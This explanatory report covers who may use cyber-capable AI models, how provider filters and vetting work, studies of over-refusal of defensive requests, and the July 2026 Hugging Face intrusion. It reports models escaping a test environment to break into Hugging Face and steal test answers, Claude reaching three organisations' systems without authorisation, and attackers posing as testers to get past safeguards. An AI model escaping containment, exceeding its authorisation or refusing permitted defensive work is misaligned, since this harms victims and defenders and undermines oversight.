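# Who may examine dangerous AI models and attack artifacts, and how access rules affect cyber defence

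## What investigators need from dangerous models and attack artifacts

Most software contains flaws, which security specialists call vulnerabilities, that let an outsider do something its makers never meant to allow, such as crashing a server or reading private files. Finding a flaw and working out how to use it used to require years of training. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of this work.

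In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release. Anthropic staff reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Defenders want that ability because they have to find the flaws before anyone else does. Somebody must therefore decide who may use such a model and after what checks. Developers now make most of those decisions through automated filters, vetting schemes and contracts, although the law and governments also set limits.

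### Three kinds of access

People arguing about access to dangerous AI often conflate three different activities, and a rule that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

A defender may want to use a capable model to search code for flaws or to write test code that shows a flaw is real. This produces new information and code that an attacker could use if they obtained it.

A defender may instead want to give a model something an attacker has already made. An attack artifact is anything made for an attack or left behind by one, such as malware (hostile software), a phishing kit for faking login pages, or a log of the commands an intruder typed. The attacker who made an artifact learns nothing from a model's explanation of it. A less skilled attacker might, but that risk is smaller than the risk of a model writing new attack code on request.

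Other investigators want to examine the model itself, to measure how well it can attack and whether its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, whether trained into the model or placed around it. These investigators may need a version with the safeguards off, because they can't measure an ability that the safeguards block. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary findings from this kind of work. UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI for the British and American governments, put Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, through cyber tasks and placed it significantly below the most recent leading models.

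Outsiders can sometimes examine a model without having access to it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, a test built by academics of how well models write attack code, and sent the academics the results and transcripts to verify. This arrangement keeps the model under the developer's control, but the developer also runs the test, and the outsiders can check only what it hands over.

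### Exploits, proofs of concept and dual-use requests

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw is real. According to Cheng and colleagues, a proof of concept shows that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, but this does not yet mean that an attacker could do harm with it.

ExploitBench shows a wide gap between proofs of concept and full exploits. It tests models on 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It divides the progression from a first crash to full control into 16 abilities, which a program checks automatically. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice on 21 of the 41, and no other model in the same set-up did so on any. In May 2026, then, a rule withholding full exploits would have kept back something rare, but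 many models could already supply proofs of concept.

Requests for dangerous models or attack artifacts are usually dual-use, meaning that an answer would help both defenders and attackers, but they differ in how much they would contribute to an attack. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) class a request to scan a private codebase for common kinds of flaw as a minimal contribution. If the user also asks for an exploit for any flaw found, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user then tells the model to find live targets and run the exploit against them, the model is doing nearly all the work of the attack. The difficulty in writing access rules lies mostly in the middle of that range, where ordinary defensive work also happens.

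### One flaw, from report to patch

Suppose an independent researcher is studying a free software library that many photo programs use to open pictures. With a model's help, she suspects that the library trusts a length written inside the picture file, so a false length makes the program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. The flaw is invented, but the steps that follow are standard.

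To confirm her suspicion, she makes a small picture file that crashes the library on her own computer. She sends this file, her proof of concept, to the library's maintainer with an explanation. The American cyber defence agency CISA and its partners in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain recommend roughly this in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Their ideal report contains a minimised proof of concept, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. The agencies also tell software suppliers to limit researchers' exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm the flaw. They wrote that limit with suppliers' own networks in mind.

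The maintainer now has to decide whether to believe her. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, advises recipients to replicate the main claims before going further. Under its *Report Validation* guidance, a report counts as credible once the vendor or an independent analyst has confirmed the flaw. Until then, the analyst weighs the signs for and against it. Working proof-of-concept code or steps to reproduce the problem count in favour, and a page of raw tool output counts against. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and Zhuo, 2025) also says that a proof of concept reduces false alarms by verifying that the flaw exists.

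AI has made this step harder to skip, because it helps people write both bad reports and good ones, and someone has to try to reproduce them all. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Jarom Brown, a security engineer at the code-hosting company GitHub, complained in May 2026 of a flood of reports with no proof of concept or with attacks that fail on inspection. A month earlier, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the reports he received were now mostly very good, and that most were evidently written with AI help. Maintainers of many other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

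The maintainer next needs to know how urgent the flaw is. One scale from CERT/CC has three steps: no public proof of concept and no sign of attacks, a public proof of concept, and reliable evidence that real attackers are using the flaw. The scale covers what is known about exploitation, but to judge how bad the flaw could get, the maintainer also needs to know whether the crash can become something worse. Sometimes it can't, or not easily. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, and Carlini and colleagues judged it less than critical because they thought a working exploit would be hard to build. But in the FreeBSD operating system, the model turned a flaw into an exploit that gives a stranger on the network complete control of the machine. A crash alone rarely shows how far a flaw can be exploited, so someone has to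 try to build the exploit or argue convincingly that nobody could. This is the defensive work that looks most like attack, and access rules hinder it most.

The maintainer writes a patch and opens the researcher's picture again. If the library still crashes, the patch has failed, but even if it doesn't, a slightly different file might crash it. CISA and its partners therefore advise suppliers to share the fix with the researcher for validation and to look for other flaws of the same class. A model that can produce variants of the original proof of concept is useful here, but asking for them would again look like an attacker's request.

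Publishing the patch lets attackers study the change and learn what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw's public identifier and the code change into a working exploit without human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Companies that use the library have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, and they can use the researcher's picture to check which of their machines are still exposed.

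Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, it listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reproduced and assessed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, more than half of them without that outside check, and had patched 629, about one in eight. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Because patches lag behind reports, that share understates what maintainers will eventually fix, but it suggests that defenders now have more trouble confirming and repairing flaws than finding them.

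### A malware sample

Another investigator, working the night shift at a hospital, finds an unfamiliar program on a billing server. She works in incident response, which means containing, investigating and repairing security breaches. She wants to know what the program does, where it sends data and which other machines have it. A model can translate the program into a readable description and draft a rule for detecting it elsewhere. As her counterpart to the proof of concept, she runs the sample on an isolated machine to see whether it behaves as the model described, then tests whether the detection rule catches it.

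The investigator's work doesn't require creating a new weapon, but everything she pastes into the model is hostile code, so an automated filter may block it. She also has only hours to finish, while the photo library's maintainer had weeks. The responders to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, turned to a model they could run themselves.

### Hosted and open-weight models

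A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every request and can refuse it, record it, close the user's account or change the rules at short notice. Many providers add a classifier, a separate automated filter that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks some of them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't recall those copies or apply the outer filters that run on its own servers, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in one evaluation. Even a model that refused all of them would only have delayed a determined user, so the result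 matters less than it may seem to.

Any decision to withhold a model's weights has to be made before they are published. Kimi K3 came out as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, with its weights due by July 27, so the British and American testers had about eleven days in which a bad result could still have changed the release plan.

Open-weight models are also capable enough to matter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

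### Who asks for access

Company security teams are the easiest applicants to check because they have an employer and a contract, and they usually want to test systems the employer owns. Incident responders are harder to check because they often work for a victim they have only just met, on evidence they can't show to outsiders.

Independent bug hunters look for flaws in other people's products, often for a reward, and some want to stay anonymous. For that reason, CISA and its partners suggest that suppliers consider accepting anonymous reports. Access schemes that start by asking for identification fit poorly with that advice. Open-source maintainers mostly receive reports of flaws in their own software. They need a model more to confirm and fix flaws that others have found with their models than to find new ones.

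Academics and government testers want to study the models, and a refusal spoils their data.

Exploit sellers are awkward applicants to vet because checking who the seller is does not reveal whom the buyer will attack. A seller may be a registered business with verifiable staff. Cheng and colleagues point out that exploit buyers value reliability because they may get only one attempt, and a seller's technical requests may be identical to those of a researcher who is proving that a flaw is serious.

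### Two errors

Every access rule will sometimes help an attacker and sometimes refuse a defender. Tightening a rule to stop more attackers generally means refusing more defenders, because the text of a request seldom reveals its purpose. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code" in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and concedes that restrictions have hindered good-faith work, meaning testing done to find and report flaws without intent to cause harm. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't help much. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening words, and all three refused one and carried out the other.

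Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a proof of concept, and ten of them are attackers. Answering everyone helps those ten along with 990 defenders. This is better than refusing everyone as long as the help adds less than 99 times as much harm per attacker as it adds good per defender. Only what the model's answer adds counts, so the decision matters less if both groups can get the same help from an open-weight model.

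Nobody knows the real ratio, and averages can hide how unevenly benefits and harms are distributed. Linder and colleagues argue that the benefits are spread thinly over many legitimate users, while a small share of attacks causes much of the total harm. Wrongly approving one request could then do more harm than thousands of correct approvals do good. However, wrong refusals are common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) records that models refused 12.2% of requests in a sanctioned defensive competition.

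People who handle flaw reports decided long ago to trust those who send them by default. CERT/CC would rather do extra work on a bad report than reject a good one, and its *CVD in a Nutshell* recommends assuming that whoever reports a flaw probably means well. This approach can't be applied unchanged to model access, because a bad report takes up an analyst's afternoon, while a model that helps the wrong person may lead to a hospital losing its records.

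### The case for restriction and the case for broad access

The case for restricting access looks strongest when a new model suddenly lets unskilled people do expert work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine, and they had a working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and the company was describing its own product, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Maintainers had at that point patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, so a general release would have let anyone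 with an account look for the rest. The team expects defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, but argues that defenders should have the capability for a period before attackers get its equal.

Those who want broad access doubt that the time gained by restricting it is worth the drawbacks. Open-weight models follow within months, and a head start for a few chosen companies does little for a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital without access. Flaws also don't stay secret while those companies work on them. Help Net Security reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, told people who find bugs with AI that somebody else has probably found the same ones. CISA and its partners warn against long embargoes partly because attackers may discover a flaw independently.

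The history of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it breaks, also lends some support to the case for broad access. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues cite this precedent themselves. However, a fuzzer only finds the crash, and a person still had to write the exploit.

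## How hosted models filter security requests, and how often defenders are refused

Suppose the hospital investigator pastes her unfamiliar program into a hosted model and asks what it does. Her request must pass several safeguards before she gets an answer. Some use only the conversation and others also use her account history, but none can check whether the hospital hired her.

### Refusals by the model itself

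Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to defeat its safeguards, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

A model can use everything in the conversation, including files and the output of any tools it has run. This context may suggest, for example, that a log comes from a victim's server, but it can't establish whether the person who pasted the log is the victim or the intruder.

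### Classifiers

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to anyone and has extra filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the cyber filter. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model trained as a classifier also examines it. Both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

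Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the filter checks files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's own words, so material the user never typed can trigger a block.

Anthropic trains these classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which security professionals do every day, but Anthropic blocks it for ordinary Fable users until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other available models could also find, is often allowed. Benign work includes patching, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering.

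By that list, the hospital investigator's requests should be allowed. Yet Anthropic warns ordinary users on its *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. One reason is what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

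Filters can block requests that are far removed from hacking. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes asking Anthropic's coding tool about options for git hooks, scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. The tool returned a notice that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days after he applied to its verification programme.

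### Hand-off to a weaker model

When the classifiers flag a cyber request to a Fable model, Anthropic's apps normally send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with Opus unless she switches back. If she does, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

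A hand-off is less severe than a refusal, but the user still loses the advantage of the stronger model. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

Companies that build Claude into their own software have to set up the hand-off to a weaker model themselves. Otherwise, Anthropic returns a refusal labeled "cyber" that names a weaker model to try. An automated incident-response tool may stop if it isn't programmed to handle that reply.

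### Account monitoring

Providers also watch for patterns across requests. OpenAI may first hold back a suspicious user's answers while it runs further checks. According to its *Cybersecurity checks* page, an account whose activity passes certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the model. The page refers to a seven-day period before access returns, and customers who need it sooner can contact support.

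A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users. If it hasn't, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation over one user's activity, so a security firm could lose access because one analyst was studying malware. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, written for an earlier model, announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, but the current rules still include both.

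Account history can also change how a model behaves. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to reduce mistaken blocks.

Account monitoring uses more information than any filter that reads one conversation, and it can detect an attack spread over many small requests. But defenders routinely ask about attacks too, so their histories can look as suspicious as an attacker's.

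### Why filters can't establish permission

Penetration testers use many of the same techniques as attackers, but with the system owner's consent. Anthropic accepts that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The proof is usually a contract or an employment record, which isn't in the conversation. An attacker can claim to have a contract as easily as a real tester can. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats a stated authorisation as useful for sorting requests but not as independent proof of the user's role.

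Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their content instead of guessing at intent. Their criteria are how much a request would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. This should at least stop models from giving different answers to the same request because of its opening words, but a security consultant and a criminal who send the same request would still get the same answer.

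Better detectors may not solve the problem either. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested several, and its main probes on a model's internal activations blocked most harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. The paper suggests giving the system authenticated evidence of who the user is and what they own or have permission to test.

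Human experts also disagree about how risky security material is. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) had three security experts rate how far each of 430 proofs of concept would take an attacker towards a working attack. Any two experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was lower or higher risk only 82% of the time.

### The student defence competition

The best-known measurement of how often models wrongly refuse defenders is *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which researchers at Scale AI published in March 2026. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the whole exercise, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

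The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as statements of inability or warnings about misuse. It counted flat refusals together with deflections and answers too vague to use.

The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening, which means configuring machines to resist attack, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about log analysis.

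The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The researchers suspect that such claims either mark a request as sensitive or resemble the false claims that attackers make.

To test this, the researchers removed the claims from the prompts but kept the technical content, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the tasks stay the same. However, the published percentages imply that fewer than 150 prompts contained such a claim, so the drop is roughly ten refusals. The researchers also don't report resending the original prompts, which would have shown how much the answers vary by chance.

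The evidence on attack words is weaker still, because it compares different prompts, and a student who writes "payload" may be asking for something riskier than one who doesn't. The researchers found that the words alone predicted refusals poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a statistical model that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of permission scored 0.57, while one that used each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. The AI models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful ones in general. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack words and a claim of permission, amounts to about five refusals out of ten prompts.

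Counting by keyword also miscounts refusals. Three of the authors labelled 200 answers by hand, and the program matched their majority verdict 80% of the time. It marked half of these answers as refusals, while the authors marked 35%. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't quite follow, because the program marked only 12.2% of the full set and so the sample can't have been typical. The figures also imply that about one in twenty of the answers the program passed as helpful was really a refusal. It passed some 2,100 answers in the full set, so the refusals it missed could roughly cancel out the answers it wrongly marked as refusals, leaving the true overall rate near 12%.

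The refusal rates for particular tasks are less reliable. The program treated the phrase "potentially malicious" as a sign of refusal, but a helpful answer about malware might also contain it. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high.

### Models from 2026

All three models date from 2024, and filtering has changed a lot since then. In November 2026, Saebo and colleagues tested ten recent models on 430 software flaws. For each flaw, they asked each model in separate sessions to find and explain a weakness in the source code, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit. They counted explanations and lower-risk proofs of concept as safe.

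Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests, and much of this is because about a quarter of those requests were for proofs of concept. Astra refused only five of the 430 requests to analyse code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest refusal rate and, judging by its figures, refused nearly half of the code-analysis requests, although Anthropic says its users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities.

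These rates overstate how often a user would get no help, because the researchers counted a hand-off to a weaker model as a refusal. They are more reliable evidence of how poorly the filters distinguish low-risk requests from high-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones.

Filters and hand-offs produced 99.5% of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, and the models themselves produced the other 28. The student competition study mostly measured the models' own learned responses, but a defender in late 2026 is much more likely to be stopped by a filter or hand-off.

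The newer results on claims of permission are mixed. Saebo and colleagues used a smaller set of tasks and added a sentence to the requests presenting the user as a student, a company security engineer, a penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. This hardly changed the responses of three of the five models tested. The share of safe requests Opus 5.5 helped with fell from 53% to between 37% and 51%, while GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests. A stated role can therefore make one model less likely to help an honest user and another more likely to help an attacker.

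Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They put 150 real questions from a security forum to eight models, which answered almost all of the plainly benign questions and fully answered 75% of the ambiguous ones. Answering a forum question is a much milder task than searching code for a flaw, which probably explains most of the difference from the results of Saebo and colleagues.

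But earlier refusals can make a model more likely to refuse again. When Yang and colleagues inserted earlier refusals into the conversation, full answers to the same ambiguous questions fell to 58%. In another test, they led up to the request over several rounds of discussion, and full answers to a mixed set of questions fell from 74% to 57%. The rate fell slightly even for benign questions. Real investigations involve long conversations, so single-prompt tests such as the student competition study may miss some of the refusals defenders meet.

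### The providers' own figures

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that hand-offs occurred in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper bound on total disruption but doesn't measure the rate of mistakes.

It also averages security workers with everyone else. If a tenth of legitimate sessions involve security and all the wrong blocks fall on them, a 5% rate across all legitimate sessions would mean that half of the security sessions were blocked. Something similar seems to have happened in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusal rates well above 5% even on ordinary material such as medical exam questions, but couldn't establish which safeguard was responsible.

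Anthropic's later comparisons are more useful to defenders. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of real cyber-related traffic, then checked how many the filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that its cybersecurity filters wrongly block requests more often than some of its other filters do. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which don't include cybersecurity.

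OpenAI expects its cyber checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. It reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, but it ran that test without the surrounding filters. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, those filters accounted for 863 of Astra's 865 refusals.

### Why a good filter still blocks mostly legitimate users

If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks can be legitimate. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 requests are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 99,000 will stop 950 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones. About five out of every six blocked requests would be legitimate.

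Now suppose a provider checks its users' identities and work, and only 0.1% of the requests from this verified group are malicious. The same filter stops 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. Vetting has cut the number of malicious requests that get through from 50 to 5, but a legitimate request is as likely to be blocked as before.

Defenders benefit only if the provider then loosens the filter. The last row of the table shows a looser filter that catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones.

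| Users and filter | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, strict filter | 950 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Verified users, strict filter | 95 | 5 | 4,995 |
| Verified users, looser filter | 80 | 20 | 999 |

The looser filter wrongly blocks verified users' requests four-fifths less often, and it still lets fewer malicious requests through than when everyone faces the strict filter. Removing the filter would let all 100 malicious requests through, twice as many as get past the strict filter in the open group. Vetting is therefore a good reason to relax a filter but a poor reason to remove it, particularly because an attacker could steal a verified user's account.

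The example treats each request separately, but defenders make many. If each legitimate request has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, a defender who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In practice the wrong blocks probably cluster, because the same suspicious file stays in the conversation. Some users would then never be blocked, while others would be blocked so often that they could hardly work.

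### The case for strict filters

Providers argue that a wrong answer from their newest models could do far more damage than one from older models. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. When Anthropic tested its models on Firefox with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

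A wide safety margin can also limit what a bypass exposes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many ways around a filter are narrow, so someone who finds one may get through only the probably harmless requests that the margin blocks. After Amazon researchers reported such a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

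Strict cyber filters may also let companies release models they would otherwise withhold. Anthropic says it accepted more false positives on Fable 5 so that the public could have the model's other abilities. That trade is reasonable for novelists and accountants, who lose almost nothing, but security workers bear most of the burden. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

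In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had posed as employees of a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests, which is a good reason for models not to act on unsupported claims of permission.

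These cases are weaker evidence for any particular level of strictness. They come from the company's own investigations, and both predate the filters on Fable. Anthropic uncovered the spying campaign by noticing suspicious activity, and then banned the accounts. This supports monitoring accounts at least as much as it supports blocking more individual requests.

A refused attacker can also turn to an open-weight model. Saebo and colleagues tested three, which together refused 15 of 3,870 requests. On the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, the models succeeded about 60% of the time.

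## The Hugging Face intrusion and the use of open-weight models in incident response

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the models then broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models for download, to steal the test answers.

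Hugging Face's security team knew none of this when its monitoring software flagged the break-in. The team had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to work out which systems the intruder had reached and which credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had taken. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intruder took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

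### The blocked log analysis

Hugging Face's team wanted AI agents to read the whole log. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. In a longer report on July 27, the company identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini).

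Anthropic classifies log analysis and incident response as benign in its published categories for a later Fable model, so these refusals look like mistakes by the company's own standard. Even a partial refusal is a serious problem, because the log entries most likely to trigger a filter are the ones containing working attack code, which investigators most need to read.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, extract traces to search for on other machines, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

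### What the refusals cost

The comparison of hours with days is between analysis with AI and analysis without it, so it doesn't measure GLM-5.2 against a hosted model that answers the same requests, or how much time the team lost before switching to GLM-5.2. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, says the switch delayed the response but doesn't give a figure either.

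The refusals delayed the analysis by a few days at most, and probably by much less. In its disclosure, published on Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and it could already describe the results of the analysis.

It's also unclear whether the delay did any harm. In Forlini's timeline, the attack ended on July 13. In its disclosure, Hugging Face lists the steps that stopped the intruder, such as closing the flaws and revoking credentials, separately from the log analysis, and doesn't claim that the refusals led to further damage. They could have, because a team that learns late which keys an intruder has stolen may take longer to revoke them all.

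The disclosure also doesn't measure the accuracy of GLM-5.2's analysis, which evidently left some questions open. Rob T. Lee of the security training institute SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. It did so because the intruder had scattered code from its test across the systems, and the team couldn't tell this code apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence.

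Hugging Face has a commercial interest in how people interpret the intrusion. Its business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed American restrictions on them. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Delangue also worried that a provider might flag a victim's account during an incident, which is plausible because providers monitor accounts for repeated cyber requests.

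That interest is a reason to be cautious about the broader conclusions, but there is little reason to doubt that the refusals happened, since other tests have found the same behaviour. The company was also more restrained than many of the people who cited it. It wrote in its disclosure that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens. CTech similarly concluded that the case didn't prove open systems better in general or give every organisation a reason to abandon commercial tools.

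### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, and encouraged other defenders to apply. It also asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved.

Admission to the programme may help Hugging Face next time, but it came after the emergency. It also covers OpenAI's models, while the refusals that Hugging Face later described came from Anthropic's. A company that wants to rely on vetted access during an incident would need to apply in advance, probably to more than one provider, and then check that its approved account can do the work it needs. SANS's Lee says, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He helped write an industry report on the incident that gives the same advice, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for the report for that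 reason.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly about the refusals. Its main published response concerned the escape. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It has since changed its vetting programme, and *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* now lists incident response and malware analysis among the work that the basic tier of vetted access supports. A responder with that access should have a better chance of avoiding refusals than Hugging Face had in July, but would still need to get approval in advance.

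### Keeping the evidence in-house

Running GLM-5.2 locally also meant that no attacker data left Hugging Face's systems, including the stolen credentials that the intruder's log referred to.

Even if hosted models never refused, a victim would have a reason to analyse some evidence locally, because sending a log to a provider creates another copy for someone to steal. The victim can revoke a stolen password, but a log may also describe the layout of the internal network or contain customers' data, which can't be revoked. The response team could remove sensitive details first, but this takes time and risks removing something the investigation needs.

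Monitoring for misuse makes the conflict worse because it gives providers a reason to keep what users send. Fable 5's terms required Anthropic to retain prompts and outputs for safety monitoring, even when customers used the model through another company's platform, according to the security vendor AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on its vetting programme also required participants to leave data retention on, so defenders who wanted fewer refusals had to let Anthropic store their evidence. Customers whose contracts ruled out retention could set up a separate workspace with it turned on.

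Providers can reduce this conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The provider doesn't keep a copy of the evidence, but victims still have to send it to someone else's servers, which some won't accept.

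Local analysis is private only if the machines it runs on are secure. The intruder at Hugging Face had moved through several internal clusters and might have been able to reach a model running on one of them. A fallback model therefore needs isolated machines and separate credentials.

### The "safety penalty"

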